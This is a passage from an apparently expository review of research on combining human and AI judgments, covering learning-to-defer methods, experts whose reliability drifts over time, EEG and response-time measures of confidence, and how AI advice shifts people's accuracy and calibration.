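Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, proved that the problem affects any loss of this form that treats deferral as just another class, so the softmax itself is not the cause. Class probabilities have to add up to 1, but a person's reliability is separate from them and can be 90% whatever they are. Cao and colleagues kept an ordinary softmax for the classes and gave deferral its own formula, whose value cannot exceed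 1.

The table shows the average error of the reliability estimates in percentage points and, after the comma, the share of cases each system deferred.

| Test | Original softmax | Yes-or-no questions | Separate deferral formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, simulated expert | 18.7, 40% | 6.1, 20% | 5.6, 7% |
| Abusive tweets | 4.0, 30% | 1.7, 23% | 1.5, 18% |
| ImageNet-16H, one noise level | 22.9, 74% | 11.6, 78% | 8.1, 61% |

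In the CIFAR-100 row, the simulated expert was right on 75% of the photographs from 60 of the 100 classes and guessed on those from the other 40. The original system deferred to it more than five times as often as the newest one and still made more errors, 24.1% compared with 22.5%. The extra deferrals would have taken up an expert's time without improving accuracy. The ImageNet-16H row uses human answers, and even the best estimates there were off by 8 points on average.

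### A person whose accuracy changes

All of these systems treat a person as equally reliable at the start and end of a session. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks changes in reliability with a recurrent network, which processes cases in order and carries forward a summary of earlier ones. At each step, the network receives the current case, the summary and whether the person's last known answer was right. This last input is updated after every case during training, but only after deferred cases once the system is in use. A simpler version does not use past answers and instead has a separate deferral output for each position in the sequence.

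To get realistic drift, Mou and colleagues looked at the 2,571 people who had each labelled 200 photographs for CIFAR-10H. Only 18 of them lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of the session, and nine of those had failed the dataset's attention checks. The researchers chose three of the 18:

- Annotator 454 was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply.
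- Annotator 1004 dropped to about 15% accuracy for a short stretch and recovered.
- Annotator 54 improved early on, declined in the second half and partly recovered.

They condensed each person's record into a 50-step curve and simulated an expert that answered correctly with the probability given by the curve, whatever the photograph showed. They also replayed the three people's real answers. The table gives the accuracy of the joint decisions.

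| Answers and system | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, system ignores time | 90.38% | 91.51% | 93.93% |
| Simulated, one deferral output per step | 93.83% | 93.52% | 94.86% |
| Simulated, recurrent network | 93.70% | 93.66% | 94.84% |
| Simulated, recurrent network without feedback | 93.34% | 93.62% | 94.80% |
| Real, system ignores time | 87.7% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
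| Real, recurrent network | 91.5% | 90.8% | 96.1% |
| Real, recurrent network without feedback | 91.2% | 91.0% | 96.0% |

The recurrent network gained about as much with the real answers as with the simulated ones, although the 0.8-point gain for annotator 54 could be due to chance. This is useful evidence because real errors, unlike the simulated ones, depend on the photograph. But Mou and colleagues derived each curve from the same 200 answers that they replayed, so the system's training already reflected when annotator 454 would start to fail. A hospital or moderation team would have to predict this from earlier sessions, and nobody tested whether annotator 454 would fail at the same point on another day.

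Tracking drift in a person's accuracy helps only if that accuracy crosses the model's confidence. Otherwise one of them is always more reliable, and the system should make the same choice all day. This happened in Mou and colleagues' test on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. They took the pattern of drift from a study of 117,402 radiology reports, in which trainees' first drafts matched the final versions less closely as the day went on, with a partial recovery around midday. When they scaled this pattern to the accuracy of real radiologists, between 69.5% and 88.5%, the drift was too small to change the deferral decisions over the week.

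They therefore amplified the pattern until the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%, and described the result as a stress test. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that an X-ray with a given finding, such as a fracture, gets a higher score than one without it. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Averaged over 14 findings, AUROC was 0.792 for a system that ignored time within the day and 0.836 for the recurrent network. With a pattern from an emergency department, the values were 0.774 and 0.806. The method can therefore follow strong drift, but the unamplified pattern suggests that a typical radiology department would gain little from it.

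The third test used tweets in groups of ten, with three invented curves for the expert's accuracy. Each curve crossed the classifier's accuracy of about 88%. When the expert's accuracy fell steadily from 100% to 55%, the recurrent network raised joint accuracy from 90.7% to 92.1%. It raised joint accuracy from 91.1% to 92.5% when the expert warmed up and then tired, and from 93.0% to 93.9% when the expert improved with practice.

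### The learned time pattern and feedback

Most of the gain on the photographs came from the pattern of expert accuracy over time that the network had learned in training. Withholding all feedback about the simulated experts' answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 percentage points, out of a total of between 0.9 and 3.3 points. If a person's accuracy always drops after 120 photographs, the system can estimate their reliability largely from the position in the sequence.

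Feedback matters more when the expert departs from the pattern, because the system then has no other sign of the change. Mou and colleagues tested this by lowering the simulated expert's accuracy by 15 percentage points for five steps. The table shows the recurrent network's gain, in points, over the system that ignored time, and how much of that gain came from feedback.

| Annotator | Gain without the drop | Gain during the drop | Part from feedback, without the drop | Part from feedback, during the drop |
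|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 3.33 | 2.43 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 1004 | 2.15 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| 54 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Feedback made up for only part of the loss. The network still over-trusted the expert during the drop because its estimates reflected the expert's accuracy in training. For annotator 54, the network without feedback did slightly worse than the system that ignored time.

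Late feedback was less useful than inaccurate feedback. For annotator 454, the contribution of feedback fell from 0.36 to 0.15 points when results arrived only every ten steps, and to 0.27 points when 30% of the results were wrong. The network can average out occasional mistakes, but an old result describes a person who may have changed since.

The recurrent network also had trouble with sessions longer than those in training. Mou and colleagues added ten steps in which the expert's accuracy stayed constant. For annotator 54, when that accuracy was 10 points lower than at step 50, the recurrent network did 1.6 points worse than the system that ignored time. The simpler version, which kept using its last deferral output, did better than the system that ignored time in every such test.

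### Why a system can miss a recovery

A deferral system learns whether a person was right only on the cases it defers, so a system that rarely defers cannot detect that the person has become accurate again. Suppose a moderator makes several mistakes before lunch and the system stops sending them posts. The last recorded result is still an error that afternoon, even if the moderator is now more accurate than the model, so the system's under-trust perpetuates itself. Over-trust corrects itself more easily, because a system that relies too much on a person keeps collecting evidence of their mistakes, provided someone checks the answers.

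Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally only to gather feedback. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and the moderator's accuracy has dropped to 60%. Sending the moderator one post in 20 lowers joint accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for as long as the slump lasts. If the moderator recovers to 98%, a run of five correct answers is about 12 times as likely as during the slump, so the system has fairly strong evidence of the recovery after about 100 posts. Mou and colleagues did not test this remedy. In their test with a five-step drop, the network's advantage returned to its usual level right afterwards, but the drop was short, and the pattern the network had learned predicted that good answers would return.

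### People the system has never seen

A system has no record of a new colleague's decisions to learn from, but training on many experts can reduce the number of answers it needs from that person. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) describes a system that learns how experts differ and then adapts to a new one from a small set of that person's answers. The paper reports that the method was effective in tests on traffic signs and skin lesions, especially when the experts varied widely. Adapting helps less when experts have similar strengths, because the average expert is already a good guide to a new one.

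*Learning to Collaborate* (Jie, 2025) represents each person and AI model by a list of learned numbers, called a capability vector. A second network uses these vectors and the case to decide how much to weight each answer. Jie argues that a confusion matrix records only the symptoms of a person's limits. For example, colour blindness affects which images someone gets wrong, but a table organised by class doesn't show this. The method could in principle extend to newcomers, but the system learns each person's vector from their past answers, so a newcomer needs either some answers or a vector that someone else has defined.

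### Choosing among several people

When several people are available, a system has to decide whether to ask someone and whom to ask. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) describes a way to do this without training a deferral system. It uses conformal prediction to turn a trained model's output into a list of plausible answers. If the list has one answer, the model decides. If it has several, the system picks the person who has been best at telling those answers apart, measured by how often that person was right in past cases where both the truth and the person's answer were on the list.

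Suppose the model has narrowed a skin lesion down to melanoma or a harmless mole. One doctor is right on 85% of all lesions but only 75% of those where the choice is between these two diagnoses. A second doctor is right on 70% of all lesions but 92% of those where the choice is between the same two. The system asks the second doctor, even though the first has the higher average accuracy.

The table compares this method with the best of four trained deferral systems when all of them used the same type of image model. It lists accuracy first, then the share of cases deferred and the number of labelled cases needed from each person.

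| Who decides | CIFAR-10H photographs | HAM10000 skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 91.68% | 81.15% |
| Best single person | 98.95% | 80.58% |
| Best trained system | 99.62%, 100% deferred, 50,000 labels | 89.15%, 15% deferred, 8,000 labels |
| Conformal method | 99.22%, 49% deferred, 1,500 labels | 89.58%, 39% deferred, 840 labels |

The difference on skin lesions is within the variation between repeated runs. On the photographs, the trained system was slightly more accurate but sent every image to a person. Bary and colleagues estimate that the trained system needs between 11,400 and 17,700 labels per person before it reliably outperforms their method. Few workplaces have that many for each employee. If someone joins or leaves, the conformal method needs only a new set of test answers, while a trained system usually has to start training again.

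The conformal method assumes that a person is equally good on every case of a given class, so it estimates that they are as reliable on a blurred melanoma as on a clear one. Bary and colleagues conclude from their accuracy figures that this often matters little. Their data give limited support for that conclusion, because the experts for skin lesions were synthetic and the researchers generated the training answers for the photographs from confusion matrices, which describe a person's errors by class alone.

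*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) presents a method that selects a group of people for each case and combines their answers, typically by majority vote. It drops anyone whose initial answer is not on the model's list, and anyone whose confusion matrix gives their answer a 50% or lower chance of being correct. In simulations with real answers from CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H, this was more accurate than choosing people at random. But everyone has to give an initial answer before the system can choose, so it saves little work. The system also rejects every correct initial answer when the model's list omits the true answer, which happens in 5% of cases if the lists contain it 95% of the time.

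Adding experts can make a trained deferral system worse. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, traced this to losses that make classes and experts compete. With several experts, Mozannar and Sontag's loss has one term for the true class and one for each expert who was right. If 20 of 32 experts are right about a photograph, 20 terms reward deferral and one rewards learning the class. Montreuil and colleagues instead use an ordinary softmax for the classes and an independent yes-or-no output for each expert. They compared the methods on CIFAR-10, using simulated experts whose knowledge overlapped so that extra experts added little.

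| Method | 8 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag's loss | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| Separate deferral formula (Cao and colleagues) | 86.0% | 78.3% |
| Yes-or-no questions for classes and experts | 90.1% | 88.0% |
| Independent outputs for experts only | 91.8% | 91.9% |
| Classifier without experts | 91.0% | 90.8% |

With 32 experts, Mozannar and Sontag's loss produced a system that was almost 20 percentage points less accurate than the classifier alone. The differences were far smaller with human answers. On CIFAR-10H with 20 answers per photograph, the new method reached 96.2% accuracy in one set of runs, and Mozannar and Sontag's loss reached 95.6%. Each "expert" there was a position in the list of answers, which a different person could fill for each photograph, so no system could learn an individual's strengths.

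### What simulated experts leave out

With a simulated expert, the researcher sets the probability that the expert is right on each case and can compare the system's estimate with it. A real person gives one answer to a case, which is either right or wrong, so researchers can check estimates only over groups of cases. Simulations are therefore good at exposing faults. A method that gives a very simple expert more than a 100% chance of being right is unlikely to work for a complicated one.

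Simulated experts are less useful for predicting how much a system will gain, because their errors are usually simpler than real ones. Many simulated experts are as accurate on blurred images as on clear ones, whereas people and models both tend to do worse on blurred images. Suppose a quarter of a clinic's images are blurred, and the model is right on 95% of clear images and 50% of blurred ones, or 83.75% overall. The two experts below are both right on 80% of all images, and the system sends each of them the blurred ones.

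| Expert | Clear images | Blurred images | Joint accuracy | Gain over the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, same accuracy everywhere | 80% | 80% | 91.25% | 7.5 points |
| Person who finds blurred images harder | 88% | 56% | 85.25% | 1.5 points |

The simulation makes the gain look five times as large, although the average accuracy it uses is correct.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by drawing the simulated answers from human labels for the same image. Mozannar and Sontag did this with CIFAR-10H, so if half the annotators had mislabelled a photograph, the simulated expert got it wrong half the time. Their system was right on 96.3% of the photographs, compared with 95.2% for the simulated expert and 95.1% for the older two-network approach. These gains are about one percentage point, on an easy task. The simulated expert also combined the labels of about 50 people per photograph,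 so the system could not learn any one person's strengths.

Mou and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues in which an expert's accuracy changes with the work the expert has already done. In Mou and colleagues' own tests, however, a simulated expert's accuracy depended on a case's position in the sequence, not on how many cases the expert had handled. A simulated radiologist therefore tired just as fast when the system handled half the X-rays itself. A real radiologist might stay fresh for longer, or might find the work more tiring because only difficult X-rays were left. Either way, the system's own decisions would change the drift in accuracy that it had learned to predict.

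## Brain signals and response times as measures of reliability

A radiologist's past answers reveal fatigue only after the mistakes have begun, and only if someone checks the answers. Asking the radiologist how sure they are is quicker, but other people's opinions can distort the reply. In *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface*, Valeriani, Cinel and Poli (2017) found that stated confidence clearly separated right answers from wrong ones for people who worked alone, but barely did so for people in pairs who saw each other's answers and ratings throughout the session.

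An AI partner can have a similar effect. In *Enhancing Decision-Making in Human-Machine Teams*, Nijjar, Promnorakid and colleagues had people play a game about containing a pandemic. Each two-member team followed whichever partner was more confident. Two versions of the AI made the same choices, but one stated 10 percentage points more confidence. People who played with that version gradually became more confident, but their decisions were no better. A system that weighs answers by confidence would therefore over-trust them.

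Researchers have therefore looked for signs of reliability that people do not have to report, mainly brain activity and response time.

### From brain activity to a vote weight

Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp. A brain-computer interface uses these recordings as input to a computer, and a collaborative one pools recordings from several people. In the systems described here, people usually answer by pressing a button, and the computer uses the EEG to weight each answer.

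Valeriani and colleagues showed people an Arctic scene for a quarter of a second and asked whether there was a polar bear among the penguins. The system processed each person's data in four steps:

1. It cut out the stretches of EEG around the picture's appearance and around the answer.
2. It combined the 64 electrodes into the pattern that best separated past right answers from past wrong ones, and measured the strength of that pattern in each stretch.
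3. It added the response time, because slow answers often reflect doubt.
4. A logistic regression converted these three numbers into a probability w that the answer was right.

The system learned from 288 trials whose true answers it knew, and the researchers tested it on the remaining 32. They repeated this ten times so that every trial served once as a test. With d = +1 for "bear" and d = −1 for "no bear", the team's answer was

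sign of (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + ... )

The weight is the probability itself rather than its log-odds, so an uninformative answer still gets a weight of 0.5. In the earlier three-student example, where one student is 76% sure of "innocent" and two are 51% sure of "guilty", this rule gives a verdict of "guilty" by 1.02 to 0.76, whereas log-odds weights give "innocent". The rule therefore gives too much weight to people who are close to guessing. In a team of two, both kinds of weight give the same answer.

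The same probability could replace q in the rule for combining one person with a model. In *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition*, Zhou and Liao (2022) propose this kind of weighting for safety inspections on building sites. They recorded EEG from construction workers who judged photographs as hazardous or safe, and used simulations to set the levels of brain activity that should count as low, medium or high confidence. Their results cover how well confidence can be decoded, so they do not show whether the joint decision would improve.

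### Where the early gains came from

The idea of using EEG to weight button presses goes back to *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Aiding Decision-Making* (Poli, Valeriani and Cinel, 2014). Ten people each judged 224 times whether two briefly flashed sets of shapes were identical, and were wrong 12.5% of the time on average. Because everyone saw the same sequence, the researchers could form every possible team afterwards from the individual recordings. The table gives the teams' error rates.

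| Voting method | Teams of 2 | Teams of 3 | Teams of 4 | Teams of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 12.5% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 3.8% |
| Weighted by response time | 10.3% | 7.2% | 6.2% | 3.9% |
| Weighted by EEG | 10.4% | 7.4% | 6.3% | 3.5% |
| Weighted by both | 9.7% | 7.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% |

Most of the gain came from breaking ties. A majority vote in a team of two or four sometimes ties, and using almost any information about reliability to break the tie is better than choosing at random. Teams of three or nine cannot tie on a yes-or-no question, and they gained little. In the smaller teams, response time did about as well as EEG, and measuring it requires no electrodes.

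Poli and colleagues replaced one participant whose answers were close to random. This made the experiment cleaner but also removed the kind of person a reliability estimate should help most to identify.

Valeriani and colleagues compared their system, which uses EEG and response time, with stated confidence among people who worked alone. Their system was better for even-sized teams but worse for teams of five and seven. Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues (2021) combined EEG, response time and stated confidence in *Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making*. In two experiments with ten people each, participants watched dimly lit video and decided whether a figure wore a helmet or a cap. The combination was generally the most accurate method. Response time alone outperformed majority voting, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest using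 it where EEG is not available.

### Signals before and after the answer

A signal that appears only after the answer cannot warn a system while the person is still deciding. In the 2014 and 2017 systems, the EEG window around the answer ran until half a second after the button press, so those systems may have partly detected people noticing their own mistakes. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used only the 1.5 seconds before the press.

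The evidence on whether brain signals reveal confidence before a person answers is mixed. In *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, Desender, Murphy and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge the average colour of eight shapes. A classifier could decode high or low confidence from the EEG after the first answer, but did no better than chance before it. But in *Cortical alpha activity predicts the confidence in an impending action*, Kubanek, Hill and colleagues (2015) found that one brain rhythm strongly reflected people's confidence in a choice they were about to make.

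Neither result shows whether EEG can predict errors. Both studies decoded how sure people felt, and Desender and colleagues trained their classifier only on trials with correct first answers. A brain signal could carry information about errors the person is unaware of.

### Decoding errors under high workload

*Decoding Decision Correctness from EEG Under High Cognitive Workload in Virtual Reality* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, September 2026) tested this more directly. In the study, 23 people wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the view from a drone. A marker locked on to each object for up to 2.5 seconds, and participants pressed a button to say whether the object was a target. In the high-workload sessions, the researchers halved the light and lowered the sun. Participants were right 77.6% of the time in these sessions and took 1.40 seconds on average to respond, compared with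 93.8% and 0.81 seconds in normal daylight.

The classifier used EEG from 0.3 seconds after the marker appeared until 0.1 seconds before the button press. Its input described how the signals at different electrodes rose and fell together. Baker and colleagues tested it on each participant after training it on all the others. It therefore needed no training data from the person it was tested on, which would be useful for newcomers.

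Under high workload, the classifier correctly labelled 61.4% of answers as right or wrong. It identified 64.8% of the right answers but only 46.3% of the errors.

Baker and colleagues compared the 61.4% with a chance level of 50%, which is too low when most answers are right. Calling every answer right would score 77.6%. Random labelling with the same share of "right" labels as the classifier would score about 57%, so the EEG added about four or five percentage points rather than the eleven implied by a 50% chance level.

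### Why rare errors are hard to detect

The classifier's usefulness also depends on how common errors are. The table shows the results expected from the classifier's detection rates for 1,000 answers at each level of workload. "Flagged" answers are those the classifier labels as wrong.

| | High workload | Low workload |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 224 | 62 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 104 | 8 |
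| Right answers flagged | 273 | 131 |
| Accuracy of flagged answers | 72.5% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy of unflagged answers | 80.7% | 93.7% |

Under high workload, nearly three-quarters of the flagged answers are right, so discarding them would remove 273 right answers along with 104 wrong ones. Replacing them with a model's answers helps only if the model is right more often than the person on those cases. A model that is right on 75% of both groups would get about 283 of the 377 flagged cases right, ten more than the person, and raise the joint score from 776 to about 786 out of 1,000. If the model were right on only 70%, replacing the flagged answers would make the joint decision worse. An estimate can therefore contain real information and still be too weak to act on, as with the break-even accuracy calculated earlier.

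Under low workload, the flagged answers were slightly more accurate than the rest, so the flag is useless as a warning. The classifier's overall accuracy was still higher, at 79.4%, because it labelled most answers correct, and most were. It also had few errors to train on, since a person makes only about nine in 150 trials at that error rate.

Rare errors would be a problem even for a much better classifier. If it detected half of all errors, it could flag at most about 14% of the right answers under high workload for a flagged answer to be more likely wrong than right. Under low workload the limit falls to about 3%, because people are more reliable and give 15 right answers for every wrong one.

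### Tied votes in simulated teams

Baker and colleagues then drew simulated teams from their participants and weighted each member's vote by the classifier's output. Majority voting was already right on 94% to 99% of all trials in teams of 16, so they focused on ties, which they defined as results within one vote of an even split.

On these trials under high workload, accuracy rose from 57.2% in teams of two to 88.2% in teams of 16, while unweighted voting stayed at about 50%. Under low workload, the same method lowered accuracy towards 10% as teams grew to eight members, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

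Stated confidence did better than EEG under both conditions. With weights based on stated confidence, teams of 16 were right on 99.4% of ties under high workload, and teams of eight were right on 94.3% under low workload. These gains are far larger than the percentage point or less that confidence ratings added to the best combinations of people and image classifiers, but the results for those combinations covered all images, not only ties.

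Baker and colleagues argue that EEG is still valuable because a system can use it before the person has answered. Their experiment does not yet demonstrate that advantage. Members voted by pressing a button, so the team could not decide before they had pressed. The EEG window also ended 0.1 seconds before each press, a moment the researchers could identify only afterwards. A live system would have to keep updating its estimate without knowing when the press would come. In a vote like this one, EEG could save the few seconds people need to rate their confidence.

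### When slow answers are more reliable

The simulated teams gave faster answers more weight because, across all trials, faster answers were more often right. On ties, however, right answers took 1.549 seconds on average and wrong ones 1.466, so weighting by speed favoured the wrong answers, and the teams did worse as they grew. Adding response time to EEG did not improve on EEG alone.

The two patterns are compatible. Across all objects, a quick answer often means that the object was easy to recognise. On a tie, everyone is looking at the same difficult object, so speed no longer distinguishes easy objects from hard ones, and the people who looked for longer may have seen more. Baker and colleagues caution that the reversal may not occur in other tasks. Before using response time, a designer would still have to check for the reversal in the cases where the weights can change the result.

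### Hard objects or unreliable answers

The EEG classifier may have learned to detect which kind of object participants were seeing instead of how reliable their decisions were. Averaged over both workloads, participants recognised 81% of targets and correctly rejected 90% of non-targets, so they made errors more often on targets. If brain activity also differs between targets and non-targets, a classifier can predict errors to some extent just by detecting which one is in view.

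A rough calculation suggests that the EEG classifier could have reached its accuracy just by recognising targets. Assume that 40% of the objects were targets, as in the same group's other drone studies. A classifier that labelled every answer about a target as an error, and every other answer as right, would correctly identify about 62% of the right answers and 56% of the errors. That is at least as good as the EEG classifier, although it uses no information about the person. The most important electrodes were at the back of the head, over areas that process vision. Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal is perceptual and does not come from preparing the button press, but a classifier that recognises objects could also rely on those electrodes.

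Object type alone cannot break a tie, because all members of a team see the same object, and lowering their weights equally leaves the vote tied. A classifier that leans towards one of the two answers can break a tie. Target trials produced more divided votes, so a rule that called every tie a target might do well without any EEG. Baker and colleagues did not include this rule among the five voting methods they compared.

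The results for larger teams give another reason to suspect a shared lean. If each member's score were an independent clue of the same strength, 57.2% accuracy in teams of two would imply about 70% in teams of 16, but the observed accuracy was 88.2%. Under low workload, a classifier that had learned nothing should have broken about 50% of ties correctly. Its accuracy was near 10%, which means that its weights consistently favoured the wrong side. The signal may also be stronger on the trials that divide large teams, and there may be only a few such trials. Training and testing the classifier on target trials alone would help to separate these explanations.

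The 2014 recordings show that a signal can reflect difficulty without reflecting reliability. Poli and colleagues found that the weights from both EEG and response time fell as the two sets of shapes became more alike, and were lowest when the sets were identical. But each person made at most one error on identical sets. A low weight for everyone does little harm in a vote among people, but a system that combined one person with a model would give the person too little weight where they were most reliable.

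### When an AI misleads the whole team

EEG might be most useful when something has distorted both the answer and the person's confidence in it. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with deliberately misleading AI cues. Seventeen operators did the drone task in dim light while the marker's colour showed whether an AI had classified the object as a target. The researchers told them the AI was not perfect. One version of the AI coloured the marker immediately and was right 78% of the time. A slower version took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

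Individuals were 50.2% accurate when the fast AI was wrong, compared with 87.1% when it was right. Teams of eight, in which faster votes counted for more, were 74.15% accurate when the AI was wrong. Adding EEG to the weighting raised this to 81.77%.

The slow AI did less damage, perhaps because people had formed their own view before the cue appeared. Individuals were right on 61.1% of its misleading trials. Teams of eight were right on all of them, so EEG could not raise their accuracy further. In teams of four, EEG raised accuracy from 85.85% to 92.79%.

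Unlike in the September study, the EEG classifier here predicted whether the object was a target, not whether the person's answer was right. Each member thus contributed two equally weighted answers, one from the button press and one from the brain recording. Combining them can correct a person's error, but it does not estimate how reliable the person is.

An earlier experiment in the series, reported in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), allows a comparison with stated confidence. People again received AI cues in dim light. The table shows the accuracy of simulated teams of eight.

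| Voting method | Wrong AI cues | All cues |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 42.6% | 89.4% |
| Weighted by stated confidence | 54.4% | 91.1% |
| EEG only | 68.3% | 91.4% |
| Stated confidence and EEG | 63.2% | 93.3% |

On the misleading trials, EEG outperformed stated confidence by 14 points, the reverse of the September result. The September experiment had no AI cues, so confidence reflected what people had seen themselves. The studies also used different classifiers and scored different trials, which may explain part of the difference.

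A working system would not know which cues were wrong and would have to use the same method on every trial, so the last column is more useful to a designer. Across all cues, EEG alone was barely better than stated confidence, and combining them was about two points better than using either alone.

### Teams that never met

The researchers assembled the large teams in these experiments on a computer from individual recordings, and none of the teams worked together. This makes the evidence look more extensive than it is. Seventeen people can form 24,310 different teams of eight, and the 2025 and May 2026 studies each report more than 11.7 million simulated decisions. But each study's decisions all come from 17 people and about 300 trials. The two groups of 17 also have the same average age and the same number of women, so they may be the same people.

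An AI that is wrong 22% of the time gives only about 33 misleading cues in 150 trials, so the gain of 7.6 percentage points from EEG on those trials amounts to two or three of them. Baker and colleagues report a very small p-value for this gain, but the teams share members and trials, so they are not independent evidence. The EEG method also selected the part of the session and the range of response times in which it could best tell targets from non-targets. If the trials used to make that choice also counted towards the final score, the reported gain is too high.

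Real teammates can also influence each other. In the 2017 polar bear task, people in communicating pairs got 33.7% of their first answers wrong, compared with 22.6% for people who worked alone. Seeing the partner's answer and confidence before answering again did not help overall. The two groups were different people, so communication may not explain the whole gap, but a simulation built from isolated participants would miss any effect of communication.

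The tasks were also narrow. Most required a quick choice between two answers about something people saw briefly or in poor light, and participants sat still in a laboratory. Bhattacharyya and colleagues expect that their approach would probably not work during strenuous exercise or intense mental fatigue, because both would disrupt EEG too much. Fatigue is also one of the main reasons a system would need to update its estimate of a person's reliability during a shift.

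## Live experiments with people who work alongside AI

Many of the reliability estimates described so far came from people who answered without seeing a model's output. At work, people often see the model's answer before they decide, and they then adopt some of its mistakes, as happened with the misleading cues in the drone task. An estimate fitted to unaided answers no longer describes their reliability.

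### How the model's answer gets into the human answer

Suppose a person is right on 75% of two-class cases and a model on 80%, and their errors are independent. The person now sees the model's answer before deciding and switches to it in 40% of disagreements, regardless of which one is right. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

| | Unaided person | Person who sees the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
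| Person right | 750 | 770 |
| Person and model both right | 600 | 680 |
| Person and model both wrong | 50 | 110 |
| Chance that an answer they agree on is right | 92% | 86% |
| Accuracy of a perfect chooser between them | 95% | 89% |

The person's accuracy rises by two points, but they also repeat 110 of the model's 200 mistakes, up from 50. A manager who tracks only accuracy would see the improvement but not the extra repeated mistakes. A system that still relies on the estimate made when the person worked unaided counts the model's evidence twice, so it will report 92% confidence in answers that are right 86% of the time.

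Real advice has a similar effect. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets in which people chose between two options with and without AI advice. Their figures imply that advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so people's accuracy rose overall, but they became less useful as a check on the AI's errors.

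Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, link conditional independence to an idealised setting where neither the human nor the AI has seen the other's output. They also describe a "dominance trap" in clinical data, where a much stronger AI discourages people from correcting it.

A designer cannot fix this with a standard correction, because people differ in how much weight they give the AI. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analysed 643 workers who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised accuracy by 21 points, yet the workers gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Those with GPT-4o would have been more accurate if they had copied its answers. Workers who underweight the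 AI pass on fewer of its errors than people who defer to it, so the same answer from two people can reflect very different amounts of the AI's evidence.

### Confidence that drifts towards the AI's

A system can prevent the model's output from influencing a person's answer by asking for that answer first, but the person will still remember earlier cases. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age and occupation. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 alongside an AI and 40 alone again, giving a confidence between 51% and 100% each time. In the middle stage, they saw the AI's prediction and confidence only after they had answered. The AI was right on 80% of those questions, and its average confidence was also about 80%.

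In the middle stage, the gap between participants' average confidence and the AI's shrank by 0.42 standard deviations. Their accuracy did not change significantly and averaged 64% over all 120 questions. About 70% of the shift in confidence remained in the last stage, when participants no longer had the AI. Participants who learned the right answer after every question shifted less, and by the last stage their shift was no longer statistically detectable. No group answered all 120 questions without an AI, so practice may explain part of the shift, but it partly reversed after the AI was removed, which suggests that the AI caused at least some of it.

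A change in people's confidence after working with an AI matters for any system that follows whichever partner is more confident. Suppose a person is right on 65% of a group of cases and reports 65% confidence, while the AI is right on 72% and reports 72%. The system correctly follows the AI. If a few days with a confident AI lead the person to report 75% on the same kind of case, with no gain in accuracy, the system follows the person instead and its accuracy falls from 72% to 65%.

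Li and colleagues measured average confidence, so their result concerns calibration more than discrimination. Recalibration could correct a shift in average confidence, but the system would have to use answers from people who already work with the AI, and recalibrate again if the AI's confidence changed.

Other work suggests that AI use can also make people misjudge their own performance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites work by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI help raised people's scores by about three points, but they overestimated their scores by about four. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports small to moderate declines in the accuracy of people's judgments about themselves, but it looked only for negative effects. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites a study of students who practised with unrestricted access to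 a language model and did not realise that they later did worse in an exam without it. These findings provide little evidence about how well people judge the reliability of single answers, because a person can overestimate their total score and still know which answers are doubtful.

### Training people to judge their own answers

If people's confidence is poorly calibrated, a designer can correct the numbers afterwards or train the people. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried training, again with income predictions. They first compared three methods in an experiment with 241 people and no AI:

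- Some participants had to explain why their answer might be wrong before they rated their confidence.
- Some could bet up to ten coins on each answer.
- Some first made 20 practice predictions and learned after each one whether they had been right and whether their confidence had been too high or too low. They also saw a summary of their accuracy at each level of confidence.

All three groups made more accurate predictions than an untrained group. Explaining and feedback also improved calibration, but betting did not. The untrained participants had the worst calibration, yet they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the explaining and feedback groups rated theirs, so people's ratings of their own calibration can't replace measuring it.

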